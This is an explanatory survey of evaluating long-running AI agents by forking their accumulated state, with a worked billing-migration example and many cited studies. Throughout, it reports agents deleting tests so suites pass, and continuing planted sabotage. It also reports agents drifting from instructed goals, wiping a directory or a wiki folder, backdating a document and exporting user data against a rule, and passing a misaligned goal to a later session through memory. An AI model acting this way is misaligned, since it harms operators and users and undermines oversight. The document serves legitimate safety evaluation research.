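# Forking deployed AI agents mid-task to evaluate their accumulated state

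## What a running agent's state is and what it means to fork it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. On each pass, it reads a record of its work so far, calls a tool such as a command line or a web browser, and reads the result. Some agents now run for hours or weeks, building up a long record of their actions, a set of notes, and many changes to the computer they work on. Any of these can affect the agent's next action. Forking a deployed agent means copying this accumulated state at a chosen moment, starting a second run from the copy, and testing that run while the original continues undisturbed.

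Most tests start a fresh copy of the model on a new task, which may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves after three days on a failing job. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) object that developers still evaluate long-lived agents "like freshly initialized models". They point out that even with the weights frozen, an agent's effective state keeps changing as it compresses its history and adds to its memory. They treat the deployed agent as a harness, meaning the software that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and manages its memory, with the model as one component. Their benchmark measures lost and outdated facts. Forking agents is one way to test the separate question of whether harmful behavior also changes as state accumulates.

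### A coding agent at step 140

Suppose a company has an agent moving its billing service from one database library to another. By step 140, the agent has tried and abandoned two approaches. At step 12, a developer told it to leave the production tables alone. Now suppose a second agent starts from the same model with the same task prompt but an empty memory.

| Part of the state | The agent at step 140 | The fresh copy |
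|---|---|---|
| Context: the text the model receives at a given step | Instructions, recent commands and their output, the second failed attempt | The task prompt and standing instructions |
| Compaction summary: a short text that replaces a long context so that the agent can keep working | One page in place of steps 1 to 95 | None |
| Persistent memory: notes that outlive a session and load into later ones | A note on where the staging password sits | Empty |
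| Tool state: files, running programs and open sessions in the agent's own computing environment | Forty edited files, a running test database, an open login to the staging server | A clean copy of the code |
| Harness settings | Permission to run shell commands without asking | The default, which is to ask |
| External state: what the agent can affect but the evaluator cannot copy | Changed rows in another firm's payment system, a colleague who has read its message | Nothing of the agent's making |

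The weights, the billions of numbers that training fixed, are the same in both columns.

The parts in the table can hold different information. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a coding agent that runs in a terminal, says that compaction keeps the user's requests and key code snippets but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. The warning about the production tables could therefore be in the saved transcript but missing from the context at step 140. Similarly, the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's main notes file at the start of a session, whichever limit comes first, so the rest of the file may be missing from the context. To know what the model will do next, an evaluator needs both the text that reaches the model and the files from which the harness will build later inputs.

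Settings also matter because they affect what the harness does with the model's output. The model may write the same delete command in two runs, but the harness might execute it immediately in one and wait for a person's approval in the other.

The parts also have to agree with one another. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring agents' environments, notes that if only some parts are restored, the history of tool calls may describe effects that no longer exist. If an evaluator copies the billing agent's transcript into a clean checkout of the code, the fork's context will describe forty edits that the files lack. The fork will spend its next few steps responding to that mismatch, and the evaluator will learn little from them about the original agent.

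### Snapshot, restore, fork, replay, resampling

A snapshot is a saved copy of an agent's state at one moment. For the billing agent, it would hold the context, the summary, the notes, the machine's disk and memory, and the harness settings, all from the same instant after step 140. How complete a snapshot can be depends on who owns the systems the agent works with. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), where an agent serves simulated customers, a snapshot holds the dialogue, the agent's memory and scratchpad, the task specification, and the database behind the tools. That snapshot is nearly complete because the evaluators built the database. A snapshot of the billing agent would be less complete because someone else owns the payment system.

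Restoring a snapshot means loading it and returning the run to the point where the snapshot was taken. If step 150 goes badly, the company can restore the agent to step 140, which removes steps 141 to 150 from the agent's record. Guo and colleagues' rollback returns the files and programs to their earlier condition but keeps the context, so that the agent can learn from the failed attempt. That suits recovery, but a test of the agent as it stood at step 140 needs the context rewound too. Restoring changes only what the snapshot covers. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is buying a laptop for a school. It saves its state before asking for approval, obtains approval, authorizes payment, and then returns to the saved state. It may then ask for the same approval again or buy from a second supplier.

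A fork is a new run that starts from a snapshot and stays separate from the original. The evaluator could start twenty forks from step 140 and let each run for an hour. Products use the word more loosely. Anthropic says the branch command in Claude Code copies the transcript. The fork function in OpenHands, an open toolkit for building agents, copies the events, the agent's configuration and metadata about the workspace. Neither is described as copying the whole machine.

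Replay means rerunning a recorded episode with the recorded results instead of live ones. At step 87, the billing agent receives the original test output without running the tests again. This works until the agent issues a command that the original run never issued, because the record has no result for it. *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the word differently. Its "prefix replay" executes the old commands again in a clean environment to rebuild tool state that nobody saved.

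The prefix is the part of the record before the point where a new run begins. Resampling means having the model generate what follows the prefix again, often many times. Because a model normally draws its words at random from a probability distribution, the results can differ: of a hundred attempts at step 141, sixty may rerun the tests, thirty-nine may edit a file and one may delete a test.

### Misbehavior that depends on the state

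That last count is the beginning of a measurement. Fix a misbehavior in advance, say "the agent deletes or disables a test so that the suite passes", and a number of steps *k*. For a state *s*, define

*p*(*s*) = the probability that the misbehavior occurs within the next *k* steps when the run continues from *s*.

The randomness comes from the model's sampling and anything unpredictable in the environment. If *p*(*s*) is 0.15 with *k* = 20, about fifteen forks in a hundred will delete or disable a test within twenty steps. *p*(*s*) is defined for a particular *k*, and can only stay the same or rise as *k* increases.

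The nearest published counterpart is the prefix value *V*(*h*ₜ), defined in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026). It is the chance that an agent completes its task when it resumes from its history after *t* steps with its remaining step budget. At *t* = 0, this is the agent's ordinary pass rate on the task.

The state consists of the task *x* (the prompt and standing instructions) and everything accumulated since, *h*. Misbehavior is state-dependent when its probability, *p*(*x*, *h*), changes with *h* while *x* stays fixed. An evaluation should test whether the kinds of *h* that ordinary work produces change this probability enough to matter. The looser claim that "the agent's behavior depends on its context" is trivial, since a model with fixed weights gives different probabilities for different input text.

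A fresh billing agent encounters no failing test in its first twenty steps, so the fact that it deletes none is not evidence about the influence of history. A fairer baseline gives the fresh copy the same files, the same broken test suite and a neutral note on the remaining work, and withholds only the record of how the work reached that state.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, made this kind of comparison for persistent memory. They first ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from one Enron employee's mailbox. Violations accumulated over time, but they also did so for an assistant without memory, because the emails grew more sensitive as the company neared collapse. Looking only at the trend over time would have attributed the emails' effect to memory. They therefore ran a fixed set of test requests against read-only copies of the memory taken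 after different amounts of use, and against the same model without memory. For the office assistants in the study, a violation counted as memory-induced only if the run with memory was unsafe, the matched run without it was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to something retrieved. The last condition matters because two runs can differ by chance. The design copies only memory, so it isolates one row of the table above.

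An agent's history may matter little on some tasks. In Shen and colleagues' pool of 150 programming tasks, the agent succeeded in all eight runs on 77 tasks and in none of eight on 28. On those tasks, the starting point nearly determined the outcome. Only 21 tasks had two to six successes, the range from which the researchers drew failed runs to study. Misbehavior is a different outcome from task success, but it could follow the same pattern, with a model misbehaving on some tasks regardless of what has happened so far and never on others.

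### What a fork adds to a full run from the start

A test that runs the agent from the first step already passes through accumulated states. Let *ρ*ₜ(*s*) be the probability that a test run is in state *s* after *t* steps. The chance that the run misbehaves in the *k* steps after that is

Σₛ *ρ*ₜ(*s*) · *p*(*s*),

the average of *p*(*s*) over the states that test runs reach. State-dependent misbehavior is in that average with its proper weight. A developer who could run enough full-length tests, on the tasks, users and tools that the deployed agent will meet, could estimate the overall rate without forking anything.

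A deployed agent has its own distribution of states, and some of them may never occur in a test, such as having three weeks of notes about real colleagues or working in a codebase that four other agents have been editing. If such a state has zero probability under testing, *ρ*ₜ(*s*) = 0, more test runs will not reach it, but a snapshot taken during deployment can capture it.

Full runs are an inefficient way to test rare states. If one run in a thousand reaches a state where the billing agent holds a production password and faces a migration that keeps failing, and *p*(*s*) is 0.2 there and zero everywhere else, the overall rate is one in five thousand. A thousand full runs would then have about a four in five chance of showing no cases. Twenty forks from a single snapshot of the dangerous state would show about four cases, without repeating the first 140 steps. The forks estimate only *p*(*s*),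 so the evaluator must learn from another source how often *s* arises.

*MiRL* (2026) is a method for training specific misbehaviors out of agents that work in a terminal. It starts from recorded prefixes because long runs vary so much that waiting for a new run to repeat a particular misbehavior would take a lot of compute.

Forks can also help explain why a run failed. A full run gives only one outcome for a whole chain of steps, which doesn't show where it went wrong. Shen and colleagues restarted failed runs from many points, eight times at each, and then narrowed in on the intervals where the chance of success fell. For the billing agent, an evaluator could fork at steps 60, 100 and 140. If *p*(*s*) jumps between steps 100 and 140, the evaluator could then swap out pieces of the step-140 state to see which of them accounts for the increase.

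### Four designs in the evidence

Few published studies fork a live deployed agent with its whole state. The evidence comes from four designs that copy different things, so a result from one may not hold for another.

The most direct design keeps the same model and copies the full state. Shen and colleagues come close to this. They gave an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, real software bugs to fix, then rebuilt the state at a given step by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container (an isolated computing environment) and giving the agent its recorded messages with nothing added. They discarded any run in which an output or a changed file differed from the record, which left 70 of 94 runs. This design estimates the equivalent of *p*(*s*), including consequences that take dozens of steps to appear. However, these were benchmark runs in containers without network access, so there was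 no external state to lose, and the discarded runs were those that printed unpredictable values.

A simpler design resamples the same model from a transcript alone. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches* with four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail an executive, generating a hundred continuations for each sentence of the model's reasoning. The scenario existed only as text, so the transcript was the whole state. For the billing agent, the same method gives a sound distribution over the next command but can't go further, because step 142 depends on that command's result, which has to come from outside the transcript. The method is therefore suited to misbehavior that shows in a single response.

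Developers can test an unreleased model by having it continue from a real prefix that an older model produced. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's deployment simulation, which does this by regenerating the next response in real ChatGPT conversations. *The Replay Gap* (2026) also recreates the environment. It rebuilds the container at 30% and 70% of a coding run, lets another model take over, and compares the result with a control to separate the effect of the swap from ordinary variation. Such tests show how a new model handles situations that real use has produced, but not which situations it would get itself into. For example, a model that is better at programming might never have made the billing agent's two failed attempts, but the test starts it just after them.

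The last design starts any model from an invented prefix. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) uses 100 short scenarios in which the model reads that it has already taken three harmful actions and must choose what to do next. Four flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose a harmful option under a neutral instruction, but did so in 91% to 98% of scenarios when one added sentence told them to stay consistent with the history. With the same sentence and a harmless history, none of the 17 models tested chose a harmful option in more than 8% of scenarios. Writing the whole prefix lets an experimenter establish, as here, that the high rates require both the harmful history and the added sentence. However, the result doesn't measure how often deployed agents end up in such a position, since the scenarios are invented. Continuation evaluations, which start a model in a run where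 misbehavior has already begun, can use real or invented prefixes, and the choice affects how their results should be interpreted.

A model may also respond differently to text it did not write. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail into a model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models changed the outcome little, while sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point changed it much more. This suggests that prefixes the model did not write might understate the effect of a real history, but Rodríguez Salgado's invented histories shifted the strongest models' behavior almost completely. The error could therefore run in either direction, and only a comparison with the model's own history can show which.

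## How the record of a task in progress changes what an agent does next

At every step, a language model generates text that is likely to follow the text it has received. For the billing agent at step 140, most of that text is a record of its own work. This record could change the agent's next action in at least three ways. The model may continue a pattern simply because the record contains examples of it. It may infer a policy from its earlier actions and keep to it. Or its original instructions may lose influence as more text follows them. If the billing agent has already disabled two unreliable tests, each of these would make it more likely to disable a third. To tell which one is responsible, experimenters have to edit the record and see how the agent's next action changes.

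### Past errors and new ones

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest experiment of this kind. Each model was given a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, yet accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on.

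Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote the earlier turns themselves, varied the share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even after a fully correct history, so length alone reduced it. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse as the errors increased. With the task *x* and the number of earlier turns fixed, the content of the history *h* changed the chance of an error.

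The effect isn't universal. Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made these models aim more at solving the task than at continuing the text, and the set-up removed earlier reasoning from the context, so the model reasoned about each turn afresh. The reasoning never referred back to previous answers, but a coding agent has to build on its earlier work, so the result may not carry over to agents. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter the model writes down and reads back at every step stays accurate where the running total fails, and attributes this to the counter needing only the addition of one.

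Errors also cluster in real agent runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 recorded runs in software engineering, terminal work and bioinformatics, in which people labeled where each run went wrong. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

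Differences in difficulty between runs could produce these figures even if no step influenced the next, so they may not show the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose a tenth of runs are hard, with half their steps wrong, and the rest are easy, with one step in a hundred wrong, and every step is independent of the others. A step would then be wrong about 4% of the time after a correct step and 43% of the time after a wrong one, which is close to the observed figures. A mistake can also leave behind a broken file, which causes trouble whatever the context contains. An evaluator could separate the effect of the record from these other causes by forking a run just after its first mistake, repairing the files in every fork, and removing the mistake from the record in only half of them.

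### Distance from the original instructions

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) directly tested the idea that instructions fade. In *Technical Report*, they put four models in charge of a simulated share portfolio. In one experiment, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) gave the agent the goal of cutting emissions, but told it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to notice when the fund reached that size and switch back to cutting emissions. All four models did worse after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong shares in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps.

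Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower on nearly every measure, which is evidence against distance from the instructions as the cause. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, as expected if the models copy their own earlier behavior. However, an agent that copies random strings can't call the trading tools, which counts as maximum drift, so the result is better evidence of imitation than of a change of goal. Most of the correlations between this test and the original drift were also not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

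Arguments that an agent reads during a task can also lead it to break its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve requests in random order. The system prompt contained a rule, and comments in the code argued against it. In one codebase, the rule told the agent to save time by relying on a stored login check. GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth request.

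Because the requests came in random order, harder requests at the end can't explain the trend. But the agent had also read more hostile comments by then, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the agent's own record. Not all of this drift was harmful, since GPT-5 mini broke the rule to be more secure than its instructions required. But in a different codebase, Grok Code Fast 1 exported user records without anonymizing them, against an explicit privacy rule.

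### Earlier acts as precedent

In Rodríguez Salgado's tests with invented histories, the strongest models seem to treat earlier actions as precedent, since they chose harmful options once a sentence told them to stay consistent. The number of earlier harmful actions needed varied by model. With that sentence, changing one of three earlier actions from harmless to harmful raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate of harmful choices from 4% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% with one harmful action and 98% with two. GPT-5.5 stayed at or below 3% with one and reached 76% with two. Smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly avoided harmful options even after three harmful actions.

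Rodríguez Salgado conjectures that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but that models treat the history as a demonstration of how the agent behaves. A simpler reading is that the added sentence tells the model to continue as before, and that stronger models follow instructions more reliably. Because of this instruction, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would treat its record as binding without one.

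In the neutral condition, which omits the added sentence, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose harmful options in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%, unlike the four flagship models. It isn't clear that the history caused these choices, because Rodríguez Salgado ran the harmless-history control only with the added sentence. Gemini's rate also fell to 47% when the options appeared in a different order.

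Each scenario offered one option that continued the harmful course, scored at 7 for harm, and one that escalated it, scored at 10. In a scenario about a student who had quietly dropped inconvenient survey data, nine of the thirteen models that turned harmful escalated by choosing to backdate a document to justify the exclusions. Escalating was unusual, at least for Sonnet 4.6. Its average score of 6.81 over the 100 scenarios implies that it escalated in only about five of its 98 harmful choices and otherwise continued, as the sentence asked.

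These results may also depend on the test format, because the models picked one action from a list with reasoning switched off. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) shows that format can matter a great deal. In one of its scenarios, a model has the goal of staying online for ten minutes, and the harmful option is to send proprietary model weights to an unauthorized party. When the model had to answer with the letter of an option, the harmful one had a probability below one in a thousand under all ten versions of the prompt. The model chose the harmful action in all ten responses when it could answer in words, and in all ten when it responded with a tool call. A rate of zero on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence about what an agent with real tools would do from the same history.

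### Taking over a run that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, came closer to a fork. They returned to the share-trading simulation with newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each of the last two with and without extended thinking. GPT-4o-mini served as the weak model. The agent's goal was now profit, and messages from stakeholders urged it to favor low-emission companies. When each model ran on its own for 30 simulated quarters, GPT-4o-mini drifted from the goal, while all the newer models kept to it with only minor fluctuations.

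The researchers then took one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten more quarters, ten times per model. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini and Sonnet usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. For most models, the outcome varied widely between continuations, so a single one would have been a poor guide to the risk. All the continuations started from the same history, and a different history of drift might have given different rates.

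What the newer models inherited was more than text. Menon and colleagues measure drift as

*GD*ₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 · (*A*ₜ − *M*ₜ) / *B*ₜ,

where *A*ₜ is the money in shares that suit the goal, *M*ₜ the money in shares that don't, and *B*ₜ the total budget. Zero means that everything is in the right shares and one that everything is in the wrong ones. The requirement covers existing holdings as well as new money. Take 30 quarters of equal budgets, all in the wrong shares, followed by a successor that invests correctly for ten quarters but sells nothing. It would still score 0.75 at the end.

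Something similar happened in a harder version of the test, where GPT-4o-mini had to spend 32 quarters reducing emissions and then failed to switch to profit. Most successors put new money into profitable shares but kept the old ones, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero. The score therefore mixes a model's tendency to follow a bad example with its tendency to leave existing holdings in place. Wording also affected the first takeover test, where GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when the prompt stated that the budget included money already invested. Some of what looks like drift may therefore be uncertainty about what the instructions cover.

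Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. Each model traded for profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet 4.5 with thinking and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. The histories contained no planted misbehavior, and the earlier trades were correct when the models made them. For two models, the record of those trades still outweighed a plain instruction. The researchers can't say whether those models missed the change or noticed it and continued anyway.

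Models that followed the system prompt in one test didn't always do so in another. When a user's message contradicted the system prompt at the start, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the most likely to drift when the history it was given already contained drift. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, nearly all the models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because the task was simpler. The agent could also reorder the whole queue at each step, so earlier mistakes left less to undo than they did in a portfolio.

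### Continuing sabotage

Trading for the wrong goal is mild misbehavior. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a study of sabotage, meaning deliberate damage to the work a model has been given. It tested four of Anthropic's Claude models in two conditions. In the unprompted condition, the model had an opportunity to sabotage its work, but nothing in its history prompted it to do so. In the continuation evaluation, sabotage was already under way.

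| Model | Sabotage, unprompted | Sabotage, continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | None | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 Preview | None | None |

Three of the four models continued sabotage that they had shown no sign of starting, but the rates were low. Even Mythos Preview declined to continue in 93% of cases. Sonnet 4.6, which Rodríguez Salgado also tested, continued the institute's sabotage in 4% of cases. In Rodríguez Salgado's invented scenarios, it chose a harmful option in none under a neutral prompt and in 98% with the added instruction. A harmful record seems to affect this model modestly by itself and very strongly when the prompt endorses it.

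Small differences between the models deserve little weight, because it takes about five thousand runs per model to reliably tell a true rate of 3% from one of 4%. When a model misbehaves in none of *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 runs. The institute also examined prefill awareness, a model's recognition that it did not write the turns shown as its own. This awareness could lower the continuation rates.

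### From a continuation rate to a risk

If a model never sabotages from a clean start but does so in 7% of runs from a planted one, its probability of misbehaving, *p*(*s*), depends on the state *s*. A deployed agent's overall chance of sabotage also depends on how often agents reach states like the planted one, so it isn't necessarily 7%.

If an agent has a chance *q* of beginning to sabotage on its own at some point in a task, the share of runs with sabotage is *q* whatever the continuation rate, because every run that reaches the state "sabotage has begun" has already misbehaved. The continuation rate affects how long the sabotage lasts and how much damage it does. The planted version may be a poor guide even to that. An agent that started to sabotage on its own presumably had something in its context or reasoning that led it to do so, and a history written by someone else may lack it.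 Its chance of continuing could then be well above 7%.

An agent can also encounter sabotage it didn't start. A company may change models halfway through a job, as in Menon and colleagues' takeover experiments. Rodríguez Salgado lists other routes: a faulty planning component, a compromised model earlier in the chain, or an attacker who forges part of the log. In such cases, *q* doesn't limit how often the state arises, and a planted history closely resembles the real situation. The risk is then the continuation rate multiplied by how often such records occur in deployment.

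Continuation evaluations also leave out the steps that lead up to the misbehavior. The billing agent might rerun a failing test until it passes, then loosen the test, then disable it, with each step a little worse than the last. An evaluation that starts after the test is disabled can't show whether the agent would have gone that far, but forks from earlier points in its real run could.

### Is it only role-play?

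A skeptic might accept all these rates but deny that they reveal anything about the model's own tendencies, because a language model continues documents. If the document is about an agent that sabotages its employer, a good continuation has the agent carry on. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed in 2023 that conversation with a language model is a kind of role-play, with the characters implicit in the context. Rodríguez Salgado cites their view as one way to understand why history affects a model's behavior so strongly. On this account, a continuation evaluation measures how well a model plays the role its context implies.

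The objection changes very little for anyone estimating *p*(*s*). The harness executes a delete command whether or not the model was playing a part when it wrote it. A deployed agent at step 140 is also continuing a document with itself as the main character. If role-play is why a harmful record leads to harmful acts, then role-play is a cause of state-dependent misbehavior in deployment too. Role-play alone also can't explain the results, because all four Claude models dropped the part in at least 93% of cases, and Opus 4.7 Preview did so every time. Whatever makes a model drop the part matters at least as much as its tendency to keep playing it.

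The objection has more force against claims about what a model would do in a run of its own. An experimenter's saboteur may be a character that the model would never have created. The model may also take the whole scene for fiction and behave differently when it believes the consequences are real, so the objection is partly about evaluation awareness. Both possibilities can be tested. Evaluators could present the same sabotage as the work of a different agent whose task the model has taken over. If the model then stopped continuing the sabotage, that would suggest it had been keeping its own character consistent. If it continued at the same rate, the better explanation would be that it was continuing the pattern. One reason to fork real runs is that the model produced their histories itself, so they contain no invented character.

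### Do runs go wrong early or late?

If most misbehavior began in the first steps of a task, accumulated history would matter little, and tests on fresh copies would catch most of it. Figures in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) seem to show that misbehavior does begin early. The paper tests a system that blocks actions against the user's intent, using runs in which an agent had taken such actions. Over 87% of 62 such runs from a benchmark of office tasks had gone wrong by the second step, as had over 92% of 148 runs from a safety benchmark.

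But the runs in the two datasets averaged 2.1 and 2.2 steps. When most runs end by the second step, most failures can occur by then even if the risk rises later. For example, if 950 of 1,000 runs stopped after two steps and 50 continued to a sixth, the average would be 2.2. If the risk of failure were 5% at each of the first two steps and 10% at each later step, about 98 runs would fail in the first two steps and about 16 afterwards. 86% of the failures would then come early, even though the risk per step had doubled. To learn whether risk grows, one has to divide the failures at each step by the number of runs still going at that step, and the reported percentages aren't calculated that way.

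The kind of failure also matters. She and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean acting on a misunderstanding or an unjustified guess, without malice. They chose the safety-benchmark tasks because the user's request leaves out necessary information, so the agent can guess wrongly as soon as it acts. Such a mistake depends mainly on the task *x*, so a fresh copy of the agent would make it as readily as an old one. Hiding a failed migration is a different kind of failure, and a three-week-old agent's willingness to do it may depend more on its accumulated state.

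The pattern is different in longer runs, such as those in the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built. In software engineering, the median failed run lasted 23 steps and the median first mistake came at step 14. In terminal work, the figures were 24 and 7. About 43% of all the failed runs they studied had no single turning point and went wrong gradually. Most of the failures were ordinary task errors, but the researchers also searched for unsafe acts and found 65. All were unnecessary for the task, three quarters were irreversible, and many came late in long runs, when the context was filling up and the agent deleted files or freed resources to keep going. One agent that had run out of disk space cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

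That example doesn't separate two possible causes, because by then the agent had both a long record and a full disk. Running a fresh copy with the same full disk but no record would help show which one mattered.

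## How memory, summaries and shared files carry misbehavior between sessions

When a session ends, most of its context disappears, but the agent's notes and summaries, the files it changed and the messages it posted can survive. An agent in a later session may read these and act on them without any record of how they were produced. Misbehavior that began in one session can then reappear in another, during a different task and sometimes in a different model.

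### From a timeout to a skipped check

Suppose the billing agent has a script that compares customers' balances before and after the migration. The staging server runs short of memory and the script times out. The agent concludes that the script is broken and writes in its notes, "Balance check unreliable, skip it." Later, the harness starts a new session to deploy the migration and loads the notes into the context. Nothing in that context mentions the memory shortage. The model skips the check and deploys code that gets some balances wrong.

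A developer who examined only the second session would see an agent following its notes. The model in that session didn't form the false belief. It might even be a newer model that would have diagnosed the timeout correctly.

The chance that the belief leads to a skipped check is a product of three probabilities:

P(skipped) = P(written) × P(loaded | written) × P(acted on | loaded).

If the agent writes such a note after 10% of timeouts, the harness loads it into 80% of the relevant later sessions, and the model acts on it half the time, then a timeout has a 4% chance of causing a skipped check in a relevant later session. The first rate depends on what the first model decides to record, the second on the harness's rules for loading notes, and the third on how readily the later model relies on what it reads. An evaluator who forks the second session just after the note loads will see about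 half the forks skip the check, more than ten times the 4% risk from a timeout.

### Losing facts and confusing them

Much of what goes wrong between sessions is ordinary forgetting. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, AgingBench, measures it in agents whose weights stay fixed and that carry only their memory from one session to the next. A program generates 50 sessions of conversation, about 122,000 tokens, in which facts appear, change and can be confused with similar ones. Because the program plants the facts, the right answers are known. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answers questions from its memory without altering it.

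Zhu and colleagues distinguish four ways such an agent degrades. The results below are for two of their ten memory systems, both run with GPT-6 Luna. One stores the raw conversation and searches it, while the other has the model repeatedly rewrite its memory to consolidate it.

| Kind of degradation | Measure | Raw history with search | Rewritten memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression: rewriting drops details | Facts missing from memory at the end | 0% | 97% |
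| Interference: similar entries crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy on facts still in memory | 37 points | 17 points |
| Revision: a value changes and the agent gives an old one | Changed values answered with an outdated version | 54% | 4% |
| Maintenance: an operator replaces the model that keeps the memory | Extra loss of stored facts | None | None |

Neither design is better overall. If the billing agent used the searchable history, the warning about the production tables would still be stored at step 140, but a search might not find it. With the rewritten memory, the agent would usually know the latest version of any instruction that had changed, but it would probably have lost a warning that a developer gave only once.

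Replacing the model did no harm in these two cases, but it could be very damaging elsewhere. With the same rewriting design, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of the facts and the newer Haiku 5.5 lost 88%. Replacing Haiku 4.5 at session 30 raised the loss of stored facts by 64 points. A company that upgraded its agent's model could unexpectedly lose most of the facts the agent had stored.

These failures are hard to notice. As similar entries built up in the searchable history, the older model GPT-4o mini rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The prompt asked for only the value, which discouraged the model from declining to answer. But when the researchers turned the questions into tasks, such as drafting an email to "my gym", accuracy fell further and most of the failed drafts still looked complete.

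To find where an error arose, Zhu and colleagues repeated each question under two easier conditions. Let *A*₁ be the agent's normal accuracy, *A*₂ its accuracy when a perfect search finds the relevant items in its own memory, and *A*₃ its accuracy when it receives the relevant parts of the original conversation. The total error then splits into three parts:

1 − *A*₁ = (1 − *A*₃) + (*A*₃ − *A*₂) + (*A*₂ − *A*₁).

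These are errors in using information, writing it down and retrieving it. For example, accuracies of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95 correspond to 5 percentage points of error from use, 25 from writing and 20 from retrieval. The researchers treat the split as a guide to what needs repair, not an exact division of causes. The false belief about the balance check had to pass through the same stages, so an evaluator could trace a harmful note in a similar way.

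### Forgetting a rule and acquiring a goal

AgingBench measures reliability and has no questions about harmful goals. A misaligned agent pursues a goal that its operator or user didn't ask for and wouldn't endorse, and it can be hard to tell from an unreliable agent by its behavior alone. If the billing agent edits the production tables because its memory dropped the warning, it does real damage, but it is still trying to do the job it was given.

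Forks can help evaluators distinguish harm caused by forgetting from harm caused by misalignment. The evaluator takes a snapshot just before the harmful act and, in half the forks, restores the facts the agent had lost. If those forks no longer do harm, forgetting was the likely cause, but if they still do, the missing facts don't fully explain the behavior. The evaluator should add only facts, such as "these tables hold live customer data", and no commands, because a misaligned agent might also obey a direct order to stop.

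### Handing a goal to a later session

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether an agent would use its memory to pass on a goal that it couldn't yet carry out. Each of their 20 scenarios has two sessions. In the first, a system prompt gives the agent a misaligned outlook, but the agent lacks the tool, permission or occasion it needs to take a harmful action. In the second, the same model has a neutral prompt and an unrelated task, and the harmful action is possible. Only the persistent memory carries over between the sessions.

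In one scenario, the first agent's prompt leads it to believe, falsely, that a folder of wiki pages is a security risk that someone should delete. Its task is read-only, so it has no delete tool, but it records the goal in its memory. A second agent, which can delete files, is asked to commit some code, and the harness loads the first agent's memory along with the request. The second agent comes across the folder, follows the note, and deletes it, destroying the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

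A run counted as a success only if the note carried the goal and the second agent then made one specific harmful tool call. A language model judged the notes by comparing them with notes from an agent that had a neutral prompt. The harmful action needed no judge because checking for the tool call was enough.

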